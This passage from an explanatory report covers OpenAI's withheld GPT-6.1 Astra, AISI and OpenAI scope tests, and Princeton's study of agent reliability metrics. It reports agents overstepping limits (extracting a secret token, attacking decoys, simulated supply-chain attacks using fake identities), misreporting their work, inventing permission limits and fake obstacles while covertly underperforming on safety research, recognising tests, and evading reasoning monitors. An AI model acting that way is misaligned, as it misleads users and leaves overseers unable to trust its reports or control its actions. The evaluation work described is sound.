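A convincing test would use new tasks, including hard ones with real opportunities to cheat, and compare the results with those from a random sample of everyday work. *EvalSafetyGap* lists what a report of a hacking rate should state: what counts as one case, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, how the testers identified a hack, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. The last item is especially useful because a model that keeps looking for another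 loophole still tends to hack, even if its score doesn't show it.

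## GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld in September 2026, and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more capable but less trustworthy. It completed harder tasks with less supervision and gave up less often. But it was worse at reporting truthfully what it had done and at staying within scope, which means doing only what the user has authorised and asking before going further. Few of the cases described so far show capability and reliability moving so clearly in opposite directions.

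### OpenAI's reasons

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication of its actions. Jain said that in tests it sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe. It also failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done. But it showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping short when a task gets difficult. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than the previous version.

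In one of OpenAI's simulations of that previous version, GPT-6 Astra, a user asked the model to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The model took a secret access token from the running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. The user had authorised debugging, but nothing in the conversation authorised the model to extract the token.

These accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give no scores, so outsiders know that the model regressed but not by how much. OpenAI's admission is credible because the company gave up a planned launch over the regression.

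### Persistence and restraint

Jain said OpenAI wants an agent that pushes through obstacles but also stops at the limits of its permission. She told the Journal that finding the right balance remains difficult, Digital Trends reports. OpenAI had met this problem earlier in the year. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused internal access to that model after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

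Persistence is risky because each additional obstacle an agent tries to get past is another chance to overstep. If an agent has a 1% chance of overstepping at each obstacle, it oversteps in about 2% of tasks when it gives up after two obstacles, and in about 18% when it works through twenty (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). To bring the rate back to 2% per task, the chance at each obstacle has to fall to 0.1%. A developer that makes a model more persistent therefore also has to make it more restrained to keep the rate of violations from rising.

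Training can also weaken restraint directly. In a hypothetical example, an agent that reaches an access restriction earns 0.3 points for stopping to ask. Working around the restriction finishes the task 60% of the time, which earns 1 point, but in half of all attempts the grader notices the breach and deducts 0.8. The workaround is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so training favours asking. If the developer cuts the reward for stopping to 0.1 to discourage laziness, training favours the workaround, even though the penalty for it is unchanged.

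The solution is to reward a well-judged question more than giving up early. This is hard to grade because both leave the task unfinished, and it requires someone to answer the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the September model, describes an agent that can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, the agent makes assumptions about routine matters but is meant to wait on consequential ones.

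### GPT-6 Astra's good results on OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. That model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to the launch post, exceeded its scope in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for Sol.

The test uses ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI chose the hardest problems and hid a second flag in the software around the test. One hiding place was an internal registry of Python packages with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Breaking into the registry took about as much effort as solving an easier ExploitGym problem, so a model that kept failing at its assigned problem had an easier target, though nobody had authorised it to attack that target. OpenAI built this honeypot (a decoy that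 reveals intruders) after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI ran the models without production safeguards.

In the system card, OpenAI gives Sol's rate at maximum reasoning effort as 55.4%, somewhat higher than in the launch post. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the decoy, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

Other tests in the card support the same conclusion. The table lists them with the one prominent result that doesn't, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

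| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the decoy | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access error | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Defied a safety monitor that had blocked a command | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in adversarial office tasks | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Drew a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
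| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The rate of overstepping, like the rate of reward hacking, depends heavily on the task. In OpenAI's tests alone, Sol's rate ranges from about one in 700 to nearly two in three. In July, AISI used a different measure and found that Sol attempted prohibited or out-of-scope actions in 12.6% of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

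### AISI's supply-chain test

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the target depends on, such as an open-source library. AISI based its test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It told the model to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the entire environment by writing the responses to the model's commands, and the model could not reach any real system.

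GPT-6 Astra wrote malicious code and offered it to simulated open-source projects, sometimes after building trust with honest contributions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it also deceived developers with fake identities and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, though AISI tested it on a smaller set, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

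The system card, published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI's own account, published on 28 September, gives a figure of 29.2% for what seems to be the same evaluation.

The later figure of 29.2% must come from new runs or a subset of the original 499, because no whole number of attacks in 499 runs rounds to 29.2%. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest sample that gives both 29.2% and 6.3% is 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Multiples of 48 also fit. Even with only 48 runs, a model with a true attack rate of 12% would rarely reach 29% by chance.

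A difference in counting is also an unlikely explanation. The later figure covers only completed attacks, a narrower category than out-of-scope behaviour, so it should have been lower. AISI more likely changed the scenarios, the settings or the version of the model. According to the system card, the institute was still running follow-up experiments. Until someone publishes the two sets of conditions side by side, it is safest to say that GPT-6 Astra attacked in somewhere between an eighth and a third of runs, depending on the set-up. Only the later figure comes with a comparison to Sol.

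In either version, the wording of the task made a large difference. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the system card's count of attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. The model made those two attacks even though its instructions forbade them.

### How both results can hold

OpenAI's test and AISI's test both leave the scope partly unstated and give the model a problem it probably can't solve. Yet Astra did better than Sol on one and worse on the other. Several differences could explain this.

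One is what the models had learned. OpenAI writes that it did not build decoy environments for training, but that it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. The models apparently applied that lesson to a vulnerable service next to the assigned target, but may not have applied it to a long campaign against strangers' software on the internet. Such a campaign looks quite different, and many of its steps are innocent individually, such as opening an account or fixing a bug.

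Completion rates for supply-chain attacks also depend on skill. If Sol and Astra each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in a fifth of those attempts and Astra in nearly all of them, their completion rates would be 6% and close to 30% despite equal restraint. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often in general. But the ratio of 29.2 to 6.3 probably overstates how much less restrained Astra was.

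In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. According to the system card, Astra asked in 81% of cases and went ahead after receiving only automated messages in 27%. A human who answered "no" might have stopped many of these attacks, but an agent working overnight would often have had no human available to answer.

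Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it rightly believed the targets were fake, the result would reveal little about how it would act in the real world. OpenAI raises this possibility in the system card but cautions that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then attacked real systems.

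The two results are compatible. OpenAI ran more tests and covered more ordinary work, so its results are better evidence that Astra oversteps less than Sol in everyday use. AISI's result is better evidence on rare and serious misconduct, because AISI is an outside body and used a kind of attack that OpenAI's own scope tests did not include.

### OpenAI's amendment of 9 September

Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain which tests it had built after training and how the decoy test related to the Hugging Face incident. It added in the change log that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh such a result together with the failures that remain, the signs that the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

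The count of zero attacks is a fairly solid measurement. The card reports another behaviour, an apparent attempt to contact other agents, in 0.2% of Astra's runs on the decoy test, which implies at least 400 runs. With no attacks in 400 independent runs, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.75%. However, all those runs involved one of two planted services and one kind of hacking problem. More runs of the same sort would not reveal what the model does in other settings, such as the one behind AISI's result, published 19 days after the amendment.

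*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a model only feigning good behaviour could still pass many of OpenAI's published tests. The system card provides some support for this concern. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Written awareness of testing therefore doesn't account for the whole difference, though Astra may have recognized other tests without saying so in its reasoning.

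### When agents misreport their work

Jain also complained that GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. For anyone who delegates work, this can be worse than overstepping, because a user who gets a false report doesn't know there is an unauthorised change to undo or an incomplete job to finish.

OpenAI had already described several cases. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, one model failed to find earnings figures for a Californian county, made them up, and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. Another had the right answer to a question about lakes but could not supply the required web citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself on how to hide mistakes from testers.

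In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra was also much more honest about its work than Sol. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, and it failed ten times as often to mention that a search tool it needed was broken. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had both models label data in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%. But Apollo declined to treat Astra's low rate as substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of the test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting.

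Meanwhile, OpenAI's own researchers had run into a different problem. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, dates the first observation to 20 August, two weeks before the launch. Researchers working on AI safety complained that Astra added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned working solutions, and reported technical obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November and called the behaviour covert underperformance.

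To test for it, OpenAI made pairs of programming tasks with identical technical content. The two versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work the model actually did. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capability framing. Sol did about equally well under both.

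OpenAI then removed runs in stages to see where the gap came from.

| Runs included | Gap between framings |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help covertly | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Runs in which the model openly refused or said it had decided to hold back account for little of the gap. Excluding the runs in which it expressed some passing doubt removes nearly all of the rest. This suggests but does not prove that doubt lowered the model's effort without any explicit decision, because the exclusion may also have removed runs that were going badly for other reasons. A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for a plan to deceive would miss most such cases, and OpenAI's monitors missed most of them.

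The company also examined records of its employees' real work with Codex. In 0.25% of safety-related requests, Astra's reasoning contained a clear decision to help less without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of requests for capability research. Given the table above, the 0.25% figure is probably a minimum.

OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically sabotaging safety research. Marcus Williams, quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggests a simpler explanation, that the model finds such tasks dubious but avoids refusing them openly. In one experiment that fits this explanation well, instructions to be careful widened Astra's gap by half, to roughly 9 points.

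This complicates the trade-off between persistence and restraint. Both models reported their work inaccurately, although GPT-6.1 Astra held back too little and GPT-6 Astra, on these tasks, held back too much. A developer that responds to too little restraint by training for more caution could therefore get a model that more often leaves work undone and misreports it, unless the developer separately rewards the model for admitting what it has left undone.

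### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after news broke that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was clearly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Independent evidence followed two weeks later from a simulated company network that AISI had built with modern defences and no deliberately planted route in. Both Astra models took control of its research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting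 position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching. But the comparison between the two models still shows a large improvement in speed and cost in less than three months.

According to the system card's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents' work, but both were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on that work.

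This kind of omission can be hard to notice. Suppose an agent imports customer records, skips 200 that it cannot read, and reports that the import is finished and the new database works. Both statements may be true, so a test for false statements would pass the report, and the user may not discover the missing records until a customer complains.

Resistance to jailbreaks also got worse during development. OpenAI responded by adjusting both models' threshold for refusing high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy. This adjustment makes a model refuse more borderline requests. It can block many attacks without making the model better at recognising disguised ones, and it may turn away some legitimate users.

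GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes make the unchanged alignment scores harder to interpret. Mowshowitz argues that tests grow more misleading and tasks more demanding with each generation, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is falling behind. That conclusion goes further than the evidence because the scores alone, like low hacking rates, cannot show whether a model behaved well or recognised the test.

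### What changed in seven weeks

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults in scope and reporting. If GPT-6.2 Astra does match GPT-6 Astra on most agentic tests, OpenAI has probably fixed most of the scope faults. Reporting has improved less. Whether or not GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than the withheld model, it is worse than the September release at mentioning obstacles, so part of the regression reached the public.

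Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. It had little time for this, because it paused training of its most capable models after an agent other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around a network restriction during training on 20 September. According to Bloomberg (2026), training had only recently resumed by the November release, with the models' internet access cut off. This limits the damage that models can do during training, but it doesn't by itself make them more restrained when customers give them tools.

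Jain said in September that OpenAI would look for the root cause. Bloomberg's account of the November release repeats what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra but gives no cause. The closest thing to a causal analysis is OpenAI's report of 4 November, which concerns a different model, GPT-6 Astra, and a different fault. OpenAI found that the gap between safety and capability tasks grew during reinforcement learning, from almost nothing at the start to 6 points at the end. It also found that, in certain tests, one of the graders used in that training scored covertly reduced help higher than either an open refusal or the full work.

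The investigation also found a suspicious set of examples from supervised fine-tuning. Training on it made models more likely to invent permission limits and to stop work on safety grounds. When researchers took the weight changes this dataset produces and subtracted them from the finished Astra, the model did more of the safety work and the gap disappeared. But further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained the behaviour, and subtracting weights is not a normal way to train a model. OpenAI concluded that it had not established the cause. Thirteen days later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

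## Princeton's measurement of agent reliability against accuracy

GPT-6.1 Astra became more capable and less trustworthy at the same time, but one model cannot show how common that is. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the reliability and accuracy of 14 models released over about 18 months for their February 2026 preprint, and of 15 for the version at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In both versions, they conclude that agents have become far more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Their data support this well for one part of reliability, whether an agent gets the same result each time, and less well for the rest.

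### How the study worked

The 15 models range from Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. Other recent additions are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The Princeton team used 165 questions from GAIA with short, checkable answers, which an agent may have to find by browsing the web, running code or reading a spreadsheet. On τ-bench, the agent handles requests from airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

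According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then varied the conditions by having GPT-4o rewrite each task's instructions in five ways that imitated hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They also used software to make 20% of the agent's tool calls go wrong, for example with a timeout, and to change the format of the data the tools returned, such as from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules, and how seriously.

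### The twelve metrics

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

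All the metrics range from 0 to 1. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It uses only the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Outcome consistency depends on *p*, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score for that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

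An agent that succeeds in all five attempts at a task, or fails in all five, has a consistency score of 1 on that task. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest has 50% accuracy and a consistency of 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency that approaches 0 over many attempts.

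The other consistency metrics compare how the agent worked on each run. Suppose it looks up a booking, checks the refund policy and pays the refund, but swaps the first two steps on the next run. It scores 1 for the kinds of action it chose, because they were the same both times. It scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for order, because turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two changes. The agents in the study generally chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order.

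Each robustness metric divides accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when users reword their requests scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. This prevents an agent from scoring low on robustness just because its normal accuracy is low.

To score safety, the team multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on the group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, implies that GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.6. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96. For the average severity to reach 0.6, at least a fifth of the runs with violations must have included a high-severity one.

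### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, the team groups tasks by stated confidence and calculates

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

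Suppose two agents each complete seven of ten tasks. The first reports 70% confidence on every task. The second reports 90% on the seven it completes and 60% on the three it fails.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The second agent's calibration is 1 − (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.75, because all of its answers rated 90% are correct and all of those rated 60% are wrong. It is still more useful than the first agent, because someone who checks only the answers rated 60% will catch every error. The first agent's ratings are accurate on average but don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

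Calibration and discrimination also differ in real agents. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, has a discrimination score of only 0.57, while Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate at 12.9%, scores 0.73.

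### What improved and what did not

The table shows scores from Princeton's dashboard, averaged over the two benchmarks. GPT-5.2 ran without its extended reasoning mode.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
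| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Safety (reported separately) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by about 26 percentage points a year and overall reliability by about 0.07 a year. This comparison overstates both trends because Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 was one of OpenAI's strongest. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a blog post by the software vendor causaLens, reports that accuracy rose by roughly 21 percentage points a year and reliability by roughly 0.03 a year for the preprint's models on GAIA.

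Nearly all of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, while consistency showed no net change. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more from run to run.

Robustness was already high in 2024, so it had little room to improve. Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rewording the instructions lowered some agents' accuracy, especially on GAIA. This may be because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a research question can run an entirely different web search.

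The choice of baseline matters here too. According to the dashboard's commentary, GPT-5.5 was no more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA. Yet Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a score of 0.79 on GAIA, while GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning scored 0.72. The team also tested GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, which is presumably the commentary's baseline.

### Comparing two different scales

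Accuracy and reliability both have a maximum of 1. Of the 15 agents, the least accurate completed 16.7% of tasks, while the least reliable scored 0.69. An agent that rose from those two scores to perfect ones would gain 0.83 in accuracy and 0.31 in reliability. Its accuracy would seem to improve 2.7 times as fast, even though its reliability had also reached the maximum.

It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score each measure has closed. The starting point for the second row comes from Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

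| Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 | Accuracy | Distance covered | Reliability | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 12.9% to 62.8% | 57% | 0.69 to 0.79 | 32% |
| τ-bench | 20.5% to 79.5% | 74% | 0.70 to 0.89 | 63% |

Reliability still lags on both benchmarks, clearly on GAIA but only slightly on τ-bench. With one pair of models, the τ-bench difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

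In their essay on the preprint, Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If so, progress is better measured by how many times smaller the gap to 100% becomes. GPT-5.5's error rate is about a third of Claude 3 Haiku's, while its reliability gap is about half of Haiku's, so accuracy has still improved more than reliability.

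### How accuracy affects the reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically produce higher reliability. This works for robustness, but only partly for the other two dimensions in the overall score.

An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, because each success adds no error and each failure adds an error of 1. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its predictability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its overall reliability rises by 0.2, although it is no better at judging its own work. That increase is larger than the difference in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. The example is realistic, since the paper reports severe overconfidence in all agents on τ-bench.

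Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92. An agent that is 10 points more accurate scores 0.026 higher on reliability on average, and about three-quarters of that difference comes from predictability. An outside reviewer of the preprint on PREreview had asked whether the metrics were correlated with each other, because if they were, the overall score could count the same improvement twice.

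The overlap between the reliability scores and accuracy weakens the claim that reliability and accuracy are separate measurements, but it strengthens the conclusion that reliability has improved little. If part of the measured gain in reliability follows automatically from higher accuracy, the improvement in reliability apart from accuracy is smaller than the measured gain.

Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. An agent with overall accuracy *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)², so at 95% accuracy it must score at least 0.81. The same minimum applies at 5% accuracy, because an agent that almost always fails is also consistent. This helps explain why Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, while GPT-5.5 scored only 0.60.

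τ-bench allows a fairer comparison. The two models' accuracies there, 20.5% and 79.5%, happen to be equally far from 50%, so their minimum possible outcome consistency is the same. Over two years, accuracy almost quadrupled, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83.

An agent can therefore score high on reliability without being much use. On GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy scores 0.82 for reliability, above GPT-5.5's 0.79. Rabanser and colleagues recommend reporting reliability alongside accuracy.

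### A corrected formula and small samples

Four readers independently pointed out a mistake in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. The formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes in five attempts scored the same as one with three. On Princeton HAL's page *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which predates the correction, GPT-5.2's score of 0.538 is 14/26, the share of tasks on which all its attempts had the same outcome.

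With the corrected formula, the same results would score between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the other 12 tasks divided. The essay's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency predates the correction and is too low. But this metric makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so the correction would raise GPT-5.2's overall reliability by less than 0.02, which is too little to explain the headline result.

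A larger concern is that some of the scores rest on very little data. The dashboard's current τ-bench figures are consistent with three attempts per task, not the five in the paper. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three on each of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five on each) gives that percentage. If so, its outcome consistency score means that all three attempts had the same result on 21 of the 26 tasks. The count was 20 for GPT-5.2, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. The difference between Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, and GPT-5.5, one of the newest, is therefore two tasks, which is too few to distinguish slow progress from none.

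Running each task only a few times also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because a few results can match by chance. On a task where an agent has an even chance of success, the expected consistency score is 0.2 with five attempts and 0.33 with three. Scores based on different numbers of attempts are therefore not comparable.

### Two benchmarks and the software around them

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one harness for each. In late 2025, the same group saw how much the harness can matter. According to Princeton HAL's *Insights*, about a week after the group published Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific research, Kapoor declared that the same model had solved the benchmark with Claude Code as the harness.

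The choice of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may also affect the trend. The team set it to zero where possible to reduce variation between runs, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so they ran at their defaults. Only one of the five models from 2024 is a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten later ones. The older models may therefore have had an advantage on consistency, and the real progress may be somewhat greater than the scores show.

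The test of tool failures was milder than it sounds. In the published procedure, 20% of calls fail at first, and the software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) finally fail, so near-perfect scores are weak evidence that agents can cope with a serious outage. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their changes to tools and data represent only part of what agents face in practice.

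GAIA had a different problem, leaked answers, which Princeton fixed for the final version. The agent could open a file that contained the correct answers, and it could recognise the benchmark from its folder names. In many cases it went straight to a website that hosted the answers. An agent that copies the correct answer gets it right every time, so such leaks can raise consistency as well as accuracy. A missing software component lowered accuracy by making the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file.

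Grading errors can also make a model seem less reliable, because an agent that is rightly confident counts as overconfident when the answer key is wrong. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort scored 0.65 for predictability on all 50 original airline tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. It scored 0.78 on the 26 verified tasks.

PREreview's reviewer also objected to relying on agents' own confidence ratings, which can change with the wording of the question, and to using a language model to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues reply that such ratings are the only practical option for most users, because developers don't give them access to a model's internal probabilities. They list the language-model judge as a limitation of the study and plan to check its verdicts against people's.

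The reviewer also objected to weighting the dimensions equally, since a bank and a research assistant need different things from an agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that each user choose suitable weights. They also chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they could not have picked metrics because they made progress look slow.

### Models released since the study

The dashboard's 15 agents include no model released after May 2026, so the study cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 follow the same pattern. Other tests provide evidence on parts of this question.

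On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon usually declined questions it could not answer correctly, while Claude Fable 5.1 usually guessed. The best models of late 2026 still differ greatly in how well they separate questions they can answer from those they can't, which fits the uneven results Princeton found for discrimination.

Princeton defines safety narrowly, as limited harm. OpenAI's tests suggest that models have continued to become safer in this sense, since GPT-6 Astra caused unintended harm in office tasks far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain test suggests the opposite, but it was designed to provoke misconduct, unlike Princeton's tasks.

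None of these results measures whether a model succeeds at the same task every time, the area where Princeton found the least progress. Repeating the 26 airline tasks with the newest models would test this inexpensively, but so few tasks would reveal only a large change.

### Three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues would stop worrying about reliability as a separate problem in unsupervised, high-stakes work only if agents reached 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

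| Accuracy | Failures per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 79.5% (GPT-5.5 on τ-bench) | 20,500 |
| 99% | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 100 |
| 99.999% | 1 |

The threshold is a judgement and does not come from their experiments. It resembles the standards of older industries, some of which are stricter. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Other settings require much less reliability. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work, even if it is unacceptable on its own.

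It is also unclear which tasks the 99.9% threshold should cover. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition does not yet transfer to agents, because agents can receive requests that nobody listed in advance and there is no agreed definition of failure. Their own threshold has the same problem. An airline could reasonably require 99.9% reliability for seat changes, but a general assistant has no fixed set of requests to average over.

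Even for seat changes, the requirement would be hard to verify. A tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99.9%. For 99.999%, they would need about 300,000. The answer key would also have to be almost perfect, since a benchmark with errors in 1% of its tasks would give a flawless agent a score of about 99%.

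## Task length at 50%, 80% and 99% success

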